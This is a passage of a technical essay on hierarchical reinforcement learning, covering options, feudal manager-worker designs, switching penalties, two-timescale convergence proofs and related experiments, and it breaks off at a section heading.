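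An agent can also learn an option's internal policy. The designer assigns a subgoal value to each state where the option might end, say 1 for the target doorway and 0 for the other exits, and the agent learns to end the option in a state with a high value. Sutton and colleagues assumed that the designer had already chosen these subgoals and left open where they should come from.

### Managers and workers

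The agent in the four-room house selects from a short list of options, whereas in a manager-worker design one level composes instructions for another. Dayan and Hinton proposed an early version, modelled on a feudal estate, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers, rewards or punishes them, and answers to a manager of its own. Such a manager is like the delivery company's head dispatcher, who assigns the day's tasks, rather than the board, which writes the mission.

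Dayan and Hinton relied on two principles, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its instructions, whether or not this serves the level above the manager. If the head dispatcher sends a driver to the wrong depot and the driver gets there on time, the driver earns the full reward. A driver who disobeys earns nothing, even if the result is better. Under information hiding, each level sees only what it needs. The driver doesn't know why the depot matters, and the head dispatcher doesn't know which lanes the driver took.

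Reward hiding gives the worker a clear target by rewarding it for following the manager's instructions, whatever the final outcome. If the worker's reward depended on that outcome, it would earn little for carrying out a bad instruction well, and it would learn to ignore instructions. The drawback is that the worker has no reason to correct a bad instruction, so the manager alone must match subgoals to the top-level objective.

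In Dayan and Hinton's maze, managers at higher levels were responsible for larger squares, and each commanded the level below either to move in a particular direction or to search the current square. Once the system had learned to follow these commands, it explored more efficiently than an ordinary learner without levels.

FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) applies the idea to neural networks that play video games. The manager's goal is a direction in an abstract space that the network learns, and it describes roughly how the situation should change over the next ten steps. The worker's reward for following the goal is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the actual change, which is 1 if the change was in the goal's direction, 0 if it was unrelated and −1 if it was in the opposite direction. The worker also receives some of the game's own reward, which relaxes the principle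 of reward hiding.

The manager in FeUdal Networks issues a new goal at every step, but the worker acts on the sum of roughly the last ten, so each new goal changes only about a tenth of the worker's instructions. The subgoal is slow in that it changes by small amounts, whereas an option stays constant and then changes all at once.

*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) uses fixed intervals for a team of agents. For example, the sub-managers might send new goals every 5 steps and the top manager every 20. The method also addresses the weakness of reward hiding. It rewards each worker according to how much better things went than its sub-manager expected after setting the worker's goal. Workers never receive the environment's reward directly, but the paper proves that their rewards are still aligned with the overall task.

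### Decision intervals and learning rates

The levels of these hierarchies differ mostly in how often they decide, not in how fast they learn. An agent may keep an option for 20 steps and then switch to a completely different one, so a long interval between decisions doesn't make the speed ratio ε small. The two-timescale theorems therefore don't apply to an agent just because its upper level decides less often.

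Some hierarchical agents also have different learning rates, but these separate evaluation from behaviour rather than tactics from subgoals. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that learns options by trial and error. In one of its experiments, the part of the agent that estimates values learned at a rate of 0.01, while the options' internal policies and stopping probabilities both learned at 0.001. As in other actor-critic methods, the evaluator learned faster than the behaviour.

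The experimenter sets the top-level objective, such as the reward for reaching the goal in the four-room house or the score in a video game, so learning can change only the subgoals and the actions.

### When to drop a subgoal

An agent that keeps its subgoals for longer is steadier, but it also spends longer on subgoals that no longer make sense. Sutton and colleagues proved a theorem about when to drop an option. Suppose two agents choose options by the same rule, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh in state s by that rule. The second agent also drops its current option o whenever Q(s, o), the value of continuing with o, is less than V(s). From every starting state, the second agent does at least as well as the first, and it does strictly better if it has any chance of reaching a state where it drops an option.

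The proof begins with an agent that interrupts an option once and then returns to its original policy. Its behavior is unchanged until the interruption, when it switches from an expected return of Q(s, o) to a larger one, V(s). A single interruption therefore can't lower its expected return. The same argument applies to a second interruption, then a third, and in the limit to an agent that interrupts whenever V(s) is larger than Q(s, o).

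In the four-room house, suppose the agent sets off for the east doorway, but two failed moves carry it the other way. The east doorway is now 8 steps away and the south doorway only 2. Continuing east is worth 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25 and turning south is worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, so the agent should turn south.

Interrupting an option when a better one is available can save many steps. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a plane by walking from landmark to landmark, with one option for each landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent completes every option, and 474 if it cuts corners by switching as soon as another option is worth more. The best possible route takes 425 steps, but finding it would require much more computation. In another example, one option brings a moving mass to rest at a halfway point and another brings it to rest at the end. The journey takes more than 200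 steps if the mass has to stop halfway, and 121 if the first option can be interrupted.

An agent can reconsider its subgoal at every step and still keep it. If its estimates are accurate, it will usually choose the same option again, because each step towards a doorway, for example, makes that doorway more attractive. The top-level objective, rather than a slower timescale, makes the subgoal stable, because it ranks the options the same way from one step to the next.

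The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true values for its original rule, that the world works the same way throughout, and that comparing options uses no resources. Real agents rarely satisfy all three. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with equally good exits 5 steps away on either side. If it picks one and sticks to it, it gets out in 5 steps. If its estimates are so noisy that it effectively tosses a coin at every step, it takes 25 steps on average. With exits 20 steps away, the figures are 20 and 400 steps.

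Accurate estimates would prevent this. If two exits are each 5 steps away and each gives a reward of 1, one step towards either makes that exit worth 0.66 and the other 0.53. Estimation errors much larger than this difference of about 0.12 would hide it. An agent with poor estimates can therefore benefit from committing to a goal even when reconsidering takes no time or computation.

### Why learned options collapse

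Bacon and colleagues designed the option-critic method so that an agent could discover its own options. The designer specifies only the number of options. The agent adjusts each option's internal policy and stopping probabilities together, in the direction that increases its expected reward.

"The Option-Critic Architecture" first tested its method in a four-room house, where the goal was moved after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two learners that used only single actions. With four or eight options, it was also more likely to stop an option near a doorway than elsewhere, though nobody had told it that doorways mattered. The experiment measured how quickly the agent's behaviour adapted when its top-level objective was changed from outside.

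The problem comes from how the option-critic learns when to stop an option. It computes the current option's advantage, A = Q(s, o) − V(s). If A is negative, the agent would do better to choose again, so learning raises β, the probability of stopping. If A is positive, learning lowers β and the option runs for longer. This is a gradual version of the interruption rule, and it can eliminate subgoals in two ways.

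Suppose an agent has two options, worth 0.60 and 0.50, and picks the better one 95% of the time. If V is the average value of a new choice, as in the account of the method in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), then V is 0.595. The better option has an advantage of 0.005 and the other has −0.095, so learning makes the better option run longer and the other run for less time. The agent also practises the better option 19 times as often, which tends to widen its lead. If the same option is better in every state, it can end up running all the time, leaving the agent with one policy for the whole task and nothing for the higher level to choose.

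The other way is to set V to the value of the best option, 0.60, which makes the two advantages 0 and −0.10. No option can be worth more than the best one, so A is never positive and β never falls. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) attribute the familiar collapse into single steps to this one-way increase in β. Even a small difference in value can cause it. With their learning rate of 0.25 and a steady gap of 0.02, β would rise from 0.5 to 0.95 in about 5,000 visits to a state, and an option's average length would fall from two steps to barely more than one.

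Both outcomes occur because the reward doesn't favor keeping options distinct and extended. Bacon and colleagues explain that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so options should shrink if the agent learns them only to increase its reward. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also predicts that extended options will disappear in the long run. When this happens, the higher level is still doing its job, because holding a subgoal brings no benefit under the reward its designers chose.

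### A price for switching

The usual remedy is to penalize the agent for switching options. Bacon and colleagues used a simple version, adding 0.01 to every advantage so that an option can continue if its value is within 0.01 of the best option's.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this adjustment in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option may take a lot of computation, for instance if the agent has to simulate the consequences of each one, whereas following an option it has already chosen takes little. They therefore subtract a deliberation cost c from the reward each time the agent ends an option. On this view, a good option helps an agent with limited time learn and plan faster.

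The cost per step falls as options get longer. If an option stops with probability β at every step, its average cost per step is

c × (1 − γ(1 − β))

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.05, this is about 0.06c, compared with c for an agent that chooses again at every step. Committing for 20 steps on average therefore reduces the deliberation penalty by a factor of about 17.

The learning rule adds the cost c to the advantage A, so learning makes an option more likely to end only if choosing again is better by more than c. In the example with a steady gap of 0.02, a cost of 0.03 changes the advantage from −0.02 to +0.01, so the termination probability β falls instead of rising.

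Harb and colleagues tested this on Atari games. Without a deliberation cost, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. With a cost, options lasted longer. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent kept one option along each stretch of path and ended it at certain intersections, where it had a real choice to make. The final scores also improved, up to a point:

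| Cost per switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In these runs, the agent counted only the penalty for the immediate switch. When it also counted penalties for later switches, the results were erratic. A penalty of 0.025 gave the best Asterix score of any option agent, 8,700, while a penalty of 0.005 gave a score of 0 in Hero. An established method without options had scored higher than every agent in the table on Asterix, Breakout and Hero, though its games began from different positions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalizing switches lengthens options, but weaker evidence that longer options are the best way to play.

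A deliberation cost c works like the dead zone in an adaptive controller, because the agent ignores any improvement smaller than c. Unlike an anchor, it favours whichever option is already running, so an agent that has started a poor option by mistake will keep it unless another is better by more than c.

The switching penalty c also changes the top-level objective. The agent now maximises the score minus its switching penalties, so it will give up some points to avoid switching. This is reasonable if deliberation takes time or money that the score leaves out. If c is there only to make options last longer, the designers have made the subgoals steadier by giving the agent a slightly different objective from the one they wanted.

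### Do longer commitments help?

Liu and Jing doubt that learned stopping rules contribute anything in the option-critic. They consider an agent that ends an option whenever continuing is worth no more than the best alternative. If the agent uses the same estimates to decide when to stop and which option to choose next, it ends its option at every step, so it behaves exactly like an agent that always chooses again.

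The stopping rule can do harm if the agent also explores, meaning it sometimes tries an option that looks worse in case it turns out better. The rule uses only current estimates, so it may keep the agent in an option that seems good and prevent it from trying others. Liu and Jing construct a case in which the resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. After a million steps, the loss is at least 15,625 units of reward, while an agent that chooses again at every step loses at most about 886. They also give a case in which the stopping rule does better, because it prevents the agent from exploring an option that really is worse.

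Their experiments returned to the four-room house. Earlier work had found that the option-critic performs better with more options, and it was natural to credit this to extended behaviour. Liu and Jing compared the ordinary agent with one that they forced to end its option after every step. In a version of the task that charged the agent for each move, the average number of steps to the goal was almost the same:

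| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Having more options still helped when no option lasted longer than a step. Under the original reward, learned stopping reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

Liu and Jing attribute the benefit to a fault in the internal policies. The standard settings amplify the effect of each update so much that a single good result can make an option choose the same action in that state more than 99.9% of the time. The option then rarely tries other actions, so it can't learn that the action is wrong. In the hardest version of the house they examined in detail, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, regardless of the number of options. But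 with eight options, all eight were stuck in the same state only 3.9% of the time, so the agent usually had at least one that worked.

Repairing the fault made the extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing trained agents with the original reward for 500 episodes, then let some of them take random actions 10% of the time for the rest of training. With a single option, this change cut the average trip from 307 steps to 55. With eight options, it lengthened the average trip slightly, from 56 steps to 60.

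These results weaken the option-critic's best-known evidence for extended behaviour, though they all come from one floor plan, tested in one grid version and two continuous ones. Liu and Jing call deliberation costs a stopgap because such costs hold β down without removing the reason it rises. That seems too harsh when deliberation takes real time or computation. Their theorems concern stopping rules learned from reward alone, and leave open whether a rule that includes a deliberation cost can be shown to help. The theorems do support the narrower conclusion that an agent gains nothing by learning when to stop if reconsidering takes no time or computation and the estimates are consistent. Any case for commitment therefore has to rest on the time or computation that deliberation takes, on errors in the estimates or on some benefit outside the reward.

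### Bratman on intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than the strongest desire of the moment. It involves a commitment, which he defended largely on the grounds that thinking takes time and effort. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday stops weighing whether to go and starts working out how to get to the airport. She also rules out plans that conflict with the trip, such as dinner at home that evening, and her colleagues in Boston can arrange a meeting.

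An intention can do this only if it resists reconsideration. People have limited time and knowledge, and the world keeps changing while they think. If the traveller reconsidered her trip whenever the weather forecast changed, she would have little time left to prepare, and nobody could rely on her plans. But a cancelled flight is a good reason to reconsider. For Bratman, a reasonable person has habits that prompt reconsideration in some circumstances and not in others.

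Bratman accepts that such habits will sometimes keep a person on a worse course, but he judges a habit by how well it serves the person over time, rather than on each occasion. Someone who never rechecks a routine journey will occasionally miss a faster route but still spend less time overall, because checking every day would take more time than the faster routes would save.

This reply is a better reason not to reconsider a plan than to keep it after finding a better one. Once the traveller has noticed that the train is cheaper and quicker, she has already done the thinking that the plan was meant to spare her. Unless changing her plans would itself be expensive or difficult, or would let down people who relied on them, the logic of the interruption theorem applies and she should take the train. Harb and colleagues penalize their agent for switching, whereas Bratman's argument is mainly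 about the effort of considering a switch. The option-critic's stopping probability still resembles one of the habits Bratman describes, because it is learned, responds quickly to the situation, and determines when the agent deliberates again.

### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists tested these ideas in the Tileworld, a simulated grid that changes while a simulated robot works on it. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes the system, which lets an experimenter vary both how the robot reasons and how the world behaves. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesised that the best strategy for deciding when to think depends largely on the environment.

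Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment to a plan. The agent scores points by reaching holes that appear at random places on a grid and disappear after a while. Obstacles block some of the paths, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available.

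The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared nearby, while bold agents kept walking towards holes that no longer existed. Performance also depended on how much the agents knew about the world and how reliably their actions worked. Later experiments in a more elaborate Tileworld replicated and extended these findings.

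A simple calculation shows why the ranking reverses. Suppose that planning takes as long as one step, the agent then follows its plan for a fixed number of steps, and its target vanishes with probability q at each step. Steps towards a target that still exists are useful, and all other time is wasted. The last column is for an agent that plans 20 steps ahead but replans as soon as its target vanishes, which it detects without using any time.

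| Chance q that the target vanishes, per step | Replans every step | Replans every 5 steps | Replans every 20 steps | Every 20 steps, or when the target vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 80% | 79% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 56% | 24% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 10% | 67% |

Each entry is the share of an agent's time that is useful. The cautious agent always spends half its time planning, so its share doesn't depend on how fast the world changes. Nearly all of the boldest agent's time is useful when the world changes slowly, but almost none is when it changes quickly. If planning took no time, every entry in the first column would be 100% and the cautious agent would never do worse than a bolder one, as we would expect from the interruption theorem.

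No fixed interval is best in every row, for much the same reason that a slow goal can lag behind a moving target. The agent in the last column avoids most of this tradeoff because it watches for the one event that makes its plan pointless. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that stayed committed until a particular event occurred, such as the disappearance of the target hole, and found that reacting to such events improved on blind commitment. An option can do the same if its stopping probability is low while the subgoal still makes sense and high once it doesn't. The designer or the learning process then has to identify the right events, and the agent must be able to detect them without much time or computation.

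## Can both levels of a hierarchy learn at the same time?

Choosing subgoals is harder if the agent is still learning how to reach them. Suppose the delivery company's drivers are new. When the head dispatcher tells them to clear the northern depot by noon, they succeed only 20% of the time at first, because they don't know the roads. A few months later they succeed 90% of the time. The southern depot is easier to find but always crowded, so their success rate there stays at 50%.

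The dispatcher chooses between the depots based on past results. If the northern depot's records contain 900 early attempts with a 20% success rate and 100 recent ones with a 90% success rate, the overall rate is 27%. The records are accurate, but most are from months ago, before the drivers improved, so the dispatcher keeps sending drivers south even though north is now the better choice.

This is non-stationarity between levels, meaning that the upper level's problem changes because the lower level is learning. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, identify two causes: the lower level's policy changes as it improves, and it also tries unfamiliar actions. The same subgoal can therefore lead to different results from one day to the next. The upper level affects the lower one too. If a dispatcher stops choosing the northern depot, for example,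 the drivers stop getting practice there.

An agent can avoid misleading records by learning only on-policy, meaning from experience that its current policies just produced. FeUdal Networks and similar designs did this. But an agent that throws away its old experience needs much more new experience, which is hard to collect with a robot.

### Correcting old records

In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) kept the old experience but changed the subgoals recorded in it. Their method, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot. At regular intervals, the upper level sets how far the robot's body and limbs should move, and the lower level earns more reward the closer the robot gets to that target.

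Suppose the upper level set a subgoal of 5 metres east, and the lower level, not yet well trained, moved only 2. The improved lower level would make those same movements only if the subgoal were about 2 metres. HIRO therefore changes "5 metres" to "2 metres" in the record and leaves the actions and rewards as they were. In general, it picks, from ten candidates, the subgoal that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current lower-level policy. The candidates are the original subgoal, the movement that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that movement.

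After 10 million steps of training, the robot reached the end of a maze in 99% of tests. It succeeded in 92% when it had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. Training on uncorrected records also worked quite well on the easier tasks, but correcting them helped substantially on the two tasks with blocks.

Nachum and colleagues also tried training the lower level alone for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This worked better than HIRO on a simple task, collecting apples while avoiding bombs. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where each stage needed different skills and the frozen lower level could no longer learn them. Freezing the tactics keeps the upper level's learning problem stable, but the tactics learned by then may not be good enough to solve it.

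Levy and colleagues make a different correction, called a hindsight action. Suppose a robot is heading for a flag, and the upper level sets point A as its subgoal, but after five steps the robot is at point B. The correction replaces A with B in the upper level's record, which then matches what a perfect lower level would have produced if B had been the subgoal. The upper level can therefore learn without waiting, as if the lower level were already at its fast equilibrium. The reward in these records can't depend on the route, because nobody knows which route a perfect lower level would have taken. It is −1 for each subgoal that leaves the robot short of the flag and 0 for one that reaches it.

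Hindsight actions include only places the robot reached, so the upper level learns nothing from them about subgoals that are too far away and may overrate those subgoals. Levy and colleagues therefore test some subgoals by making the lower level follow its current policy without experimenting, and the upper level receives a penalty of −5 if the robot doesn't arrive within five steps. In all their tasks, agents with three levels did better than agents with two, which did better than agents with one.

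Their method also beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), both corrections sped up learning in a U-shaped maze, but HIRO's worked better. The two comparisons used different tasks, and in the earlier one HIRO also lacked a second technique, which rewrites the final goal as well as the subgoals and helps when rewards are rare. So the better correction probably depends on the task. Neither method came with a proof that both levels would settle.

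### Feudal Q-learning

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) uses timescale separation instead of correcting old records. In its method, Feudal Q-learning, the upper level decides less often and also learns more slowly, which makes the two-timescale theorems relevant.

The upper level sets a subgoal ω every m steps, and the lower level chooses an action u at every step. Each level keeps a table of estimated values, and updates it as follows:

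change in Q_up(s, ω) = b(n) × [R + γᵐ max Q_up(s′, ω′) − Q_up(s, ω)]

change in Q_low(z, u) = a(n) × [r + γ max Q_low(z′, u′) − Q_low(z, u)]

Here s is the state when the upper level sets the subgoal, s′ is the state m steps later, and R is the discounted environment reward between the two. The lower level's state z also includes the current subgoal and the time since the upper level set it. The designer chooses the lower level's reward r, which usually depends on reaching the subgoal. The discount factor γ may differ between the levels.

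For example, suppose a subgoal's current estimated value is 0.40, the agent collects no reward while pursuing it, and the best subgoal available afterwards is worth 0.60. With γ = 0.99 and m = 10, this experience gives a new estimate of 0.99¹⁰ × 0.60 ≈ 0.54. With b(n) = 0.02, the upper level raises its estimate from 0.40 to only about 0.403.

The two updates are coupled because the lower level's actions determine R and s′, and the upper level's choices determine which subgoals the lower level practises. In the coupled-system notation, x is the lower table and y is the upper one, and the speed ratio b(n)/a(n) must tend to zero, as in Borkar's theorem. Even when y changes slowly, the agent can switch subgoals suddenly, because a tiny change in y can reverse the order of two subgoals with almost equal values.

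The theorem says that both tables stay bounded and converge, with probability 1, to values that are optimal given the other level's optimal policy. Its main assumptions are:

- There are finitely many states, actions and subgoals, and the rewards are bounded.
- The step sizes satisfy Borkar's conditions.
- Both levels learn on-policy, and a small change in a table changes the probabilities of its choices by at most a proportional amount.
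- Each level tries every choice infinitely often but explores less and less, so that in the limit it always picks the best one.

The third assumption allows a softmax rule, which gives each choice a probability that rises smoothly with its value. It excludes the common rule of picking the best choice most of the time and a random one otherwise, because that rule's probabilities change abruptly when two values cross. It also excludes learning from stored experience, which HIRO and hindsight actions were designed to use. Feudal Q-learning doesn't reuse old experience, so it avoids being misled by it, and its upper level learns slowly, which gives the lower level time to adapt.

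### A gap in the proof

The proof has two steps. In the first, y is fixed. Discounting makes the lower update a contraction, so x converges to a single fast equilibrium λ(y). In the second, x is at λ(y), and Manenti and Iannelli argue that discounting makes the upper update a contraction too.

That would be true if the lower level's behaviour were fixed, but λ(y) changes with y. The lower level's objective includes rewards beyond its current subgoal, so its best action can depend on which subgoal is likely to come next. The short proof of the second step doesn't address this dependence.

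For example, a dispatcher assigns a driver a popular round or an unpopular one each time the driver is at headquarters. The popular round pays the driver 1, earns the company nothing and ends at the northern depot. The unpopular round pays the driver nothing, earns the company 0.5 and makes the driver quit. At the depot, the driver can bring back a load, which earns the company 1 but pays the driver nothing, or wait there and be paid 0.3 a day. The penalty for refusing a round is so large that the driver never refuses. The discount factor is 0.9.

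If the dispatcher assigns popular rounds, the driver brings the loads back to get the next round. This is worth about 4.7 to the company, so popular rounds are the dispatcher's best choice. But if the dispatcher assigns unpopular rounds, a driver at the depot would rather wait there. A popular round then earns the company nothing, so the unpopular one, at 0.5, is the better choice. In both cases, the dispatcher's rule and the driver's rule are best responses to each other. The reduced dynamics therefore don't have the single equilibrium that Borkar's theorem requires, one that attracts every starting point.

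The argument does work if the lower level ignores all rewards after its current subgoal ends, because its best behaviour then no longer depends on y. Manenti and Iannelli describe an earlier result from 2023 in which the lower level's problem was independent of the upper level's policy. They present two-way influence between the levels as their advance, but that part of the theorem needs a further condition.

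The same example affects the paper's interpretation of the limit as the solution of a game. The paper describes the limit as both a Nash equilibrium, where neither level can do better by changing alone, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits to a rule first, knowing how the follower will respond. The slow upper level is the leader and the fast lower level is the follower.

In the driver example, both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but a leader would choose only the first. A dispatcher who committed to popular rounds would soon have drivers bringing loads back. The upper update values each subgoal by how the lower level behaves now, so it doesn't look ahead like this. Learning slowly gives the lower level time to respond, but doesn't make the upper level anticipate the response. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if the lower level's best behaviour is independent of y.

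### The gridworld tests

Manenti and Iannelli tested the method in a grid of rooms, where the agent had to find a green square by turning and moving forward. The upper level chose squares for the lower level to reach. With their standard settings, the upper level's step size starts at about 5% of the lower level's and falls to about 2% after a million updates.

After about 886 episodes of 300 steps each, the agent reliably collected a total reward of 49 per episode, and it approached the same reward as ordinary Q-learning without levels. A faster upper level sped up learning, but one that was too fast kept the agent from reaching the best policy. These results, averaged over five runs, fit the theory, but they come from one map where the two levels had little reason to conflict.

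In another test, the lower level received some of the environment's reward as well as its reward for reaching subgoals. Relaxing the principle of reward hiding in this way sped up learning, as relaxing it had in earlier practice.

They then moved the green square to a different room. An agent that had already learned to reach the square in its original location needed about 6,816 episodes to learn the new task, compared with 8,620 for an agent that started from scratch, and it earned more reward in the end. The 21% reduction doesn't count the 5,000 episodes of earlier training, so it is useful only if the first task was worth learning anyway or if more tasks follow. The experienced agent's lower level had also stopped exploring, which may account for some of the difference.

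### Synchronised learning rates

In *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026) prove convergence without letting the speed ratio tend to zero. They consider a firm that makes one long-term decision per period, such as how much stock to order, and then K short-term ones, such as what price to offer each customer. The long-term and short-term policies both learn to maximise the same discounted profit.

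Let η_up and η_low be the two learning rates, M the number of short-term updates per period, and Γ the discount factor from one period to the next. The learning rates must satisfy

M η_low = K/(1 − Γ) × η_up

With K = 20 and Γ = 0.9, the factor K/(1 − Γ) is 200. If the short-term policy updates ten times per period, its learning rate must be 20 times the long-term one, so the speed ratio stays at 0.05. With 200 updates per period, the two rates would be equal. The condition therefore fixes how far the short-term policy moves in each period, regardless of how many updates it makes.

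The factor comes from how the proof divides the firm's shortfall, which is the difference between its profit and the best possible profit. One part is due to long-term decisions and the other to short-term ones. The short-term part has weight K/(1 − Γ), because each period has K such decisions and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − Γ). Each update brings its policy closer to the optimal one, in proportion to the learning rate and that policy's part of the shortfall. With synchronised rates, the two improvements add up to the long-term rate times the total shortfall, apart from small errors proportional to the square of the rate.

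If η_up = 1/√T, where T is the number of periods, the average shortfall over those periods is at most a constant divided by √T, so running four times as long halves the bound. If policies always lose profit in proportion to their distance from the optimum, poor decisions are easier to recognise and the bound improves to order (log T)/T.

### Why the two conditions differ

These results may seem to conflict, since one requires the speed ratio to vanish and the other keeps it fixed. But both conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and they apply to different problems:

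| | Feudal Q-learning | Synchronised learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Can differ between levels | Same profit for both levels |
| Speed ratio | Tends to zero | Fixed by K, M and Γ |
| Information | Noisy experience | Exact advantage of every choice |
| Stated result | Both tables converge | Average shortfall is of order 1/√T |

The shared reward matters most. If the driver in the earlier example received the company's profit instead of a separate wage, bringing back the load would be best whichever round came next, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. The short-term policy in Cho and colleagues' model also sees the long-term decision before it acts, so the two policies behave like a single decision-maker and can improve at the same time without working against each other.

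When the two levels have different rewards, a change that raises the lower level's reward may reduce the upper level's. The upper level then can't evaluate a subgoal correctly until the lower level's policy has settled, which is the reason for a large timescale gap.

Exact information also makes the fixed ratio easier to justify. Cho and colleagues' proof leaves out sampling noise and errors in estimated values, whereas Feudal Q-learning needs shrinking steps to average out its noise. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that a fixed ratio can also work with noise in linear systems, but it has to be small enough for the particular system.

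### The used-car study

Cho and colleagues applied their method to a simulated used-car dealer that sold three classes of vehicle. They compared learning at both levels with learning only prices, learning only orders, and using fixed rules for both. Each comparison used 30 simulated histories, with the same customers and disruptions for every method. Cumulative profits over the main evaluation period, in millions of dollars, were:

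| Disruption | Fixed rules | Learns orders only | Learns prices only | Learns both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 526.8 | 648.3 | 672.8 |
| Demand | 517.2 | 522.9 | 667.2 | 677.1 |
| Supply | 469.5 | 480.1 | 628.2 | 609.2 |
| Both at once | 467.3 | 480.0 | 608.7 | 664.7 |

Most of the gain came from fast tactics. Learning orders as well as prices raised profit by 9.2% when demand and supply shocks occurred together. In the first three rows, the difference between learning both and learning only prices is within the statistical uncertainty. Under supply shocks, learning only prices had the higher average. Better ordering rules are of little immediate use when suppliers can't deliver.

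In a second experiment, a combined shock lasted 300 periods. During the shock, learning both earned 11.8% more than learning only prices. Combining the two helped most clearly during the recovery, when it added about $53,000 per period beyond the sum of their separate gains. During that time, new orders were rebuilding the stock while prices determined how quickly it sold.

These are good results for joint learning, but they don't test the theorem. The pricing policy learned from its own reward, based on sales margins, the cost of holding stock and missed sales, rather than from the dealer's total profit. The method also used estimated advantages rather than exact ones. Finally, Cho and colleagues trained the pricing policy for 350 periods and let the ordering policy adapt to it for another 100 before training both jointly. They first let the fast level settle, which is close to the approach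 the two-timescale argument supports.

### Timescales or exploration?

Learning at both levels simultaneously can work well for reasons unrelated to the gap between their timescales. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum and colleagues varied how long the upper level kept each subgoal. The duration had some effect on performance, but not enough to explain the hierarchical agents' large advantage over agents without a hierarchy.

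They then separated the effect of hierarchy on training from its effect on exploration. With exploration held equal, hierarchical training helped only because it learned from rewards summed over several steps, which let a distant reward affect the learning of earlier decisions more quickly. An agent without levels can learn from the same sums. When they also gave agents without levels two exploration strategies inspired by hierarchy, those agents became competitive with the hierarchical ones.

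A hierarchical agent's success is therefore weak evidence that separating slow goals from fast tactics caused it. Manenti and Iannelli's test of different upper-level learning rates is the most direct evidence here, because it changed only the speed ratio between the levels.

### What stays fixed

Like the proofs for actor-critic learning, both convergence theorems assume a fixed top-level reward, so they address only whether the choice of subgoals settles under that reward. When Manenti and Iannelli moved the green square, they changed the reward from outside, and the agent correctly learned new subgoals to match, but it would have done the same if the square had moved by mistake.

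## What happens to goals that evolve while behaviour is learned?

Manenti and Iannelli chose the new reward themselves when they moved the green square, but in nature, selection shapes what animals want over many generations, and each animal learns within its lifetime how to get it. Behaviour is again the fast variable x, but the slow variable y is now the mix of goals in a population. Each individual's goal can stay fixed from birth while the mix changes, because individuals with some goals leave more offspring than others.

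### Sandholm's two-speed model

*Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 1998) models a large population whose members repeatedly choose between two strategies, A and B. Each strategy's fitness depends on x, the share of the population choosing A. Each individual also has a bias α towards A, which can be negative. People choose based on both fitness and bias, but only fitness determines how well they reproduce.

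For example, suppose many delivery firms choose between two formats for parcel labels, and a share x of them use format A. Firms with the same format can pass parcels to one another, so a firm earns x with format A and 1 − x with format B. An owner with bias α towards A uses it if x + α is at least 1 − x, so the bias threshold θ is 1 − 2x. Behaviour is in equilibrium when the share of owners with biases above θ is x.

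Selection then changes the mix of biases. Suppose profitable firms open more branches, whose managers share the owner's tastes, and a firm's growth rate is its earnings minus the average. If 40% of firms use A and earn 0.4, while the others earn 0.6, the average is 0.52. The share of firms with any given bias above the threshold, which use A, therefore shrinks at 12% per unit of time, and the share with any given bias below it grows at 8%. Firms that use the same format grow at the same rate, however different their owners' tastes.

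Sandholm assumes that learning is so much faster than selection that behaviour is always in equilibrium for the current biases. In the coupled-system notation, x always equals λ(y).

### Why smooth changes in preference can make behaviour jump

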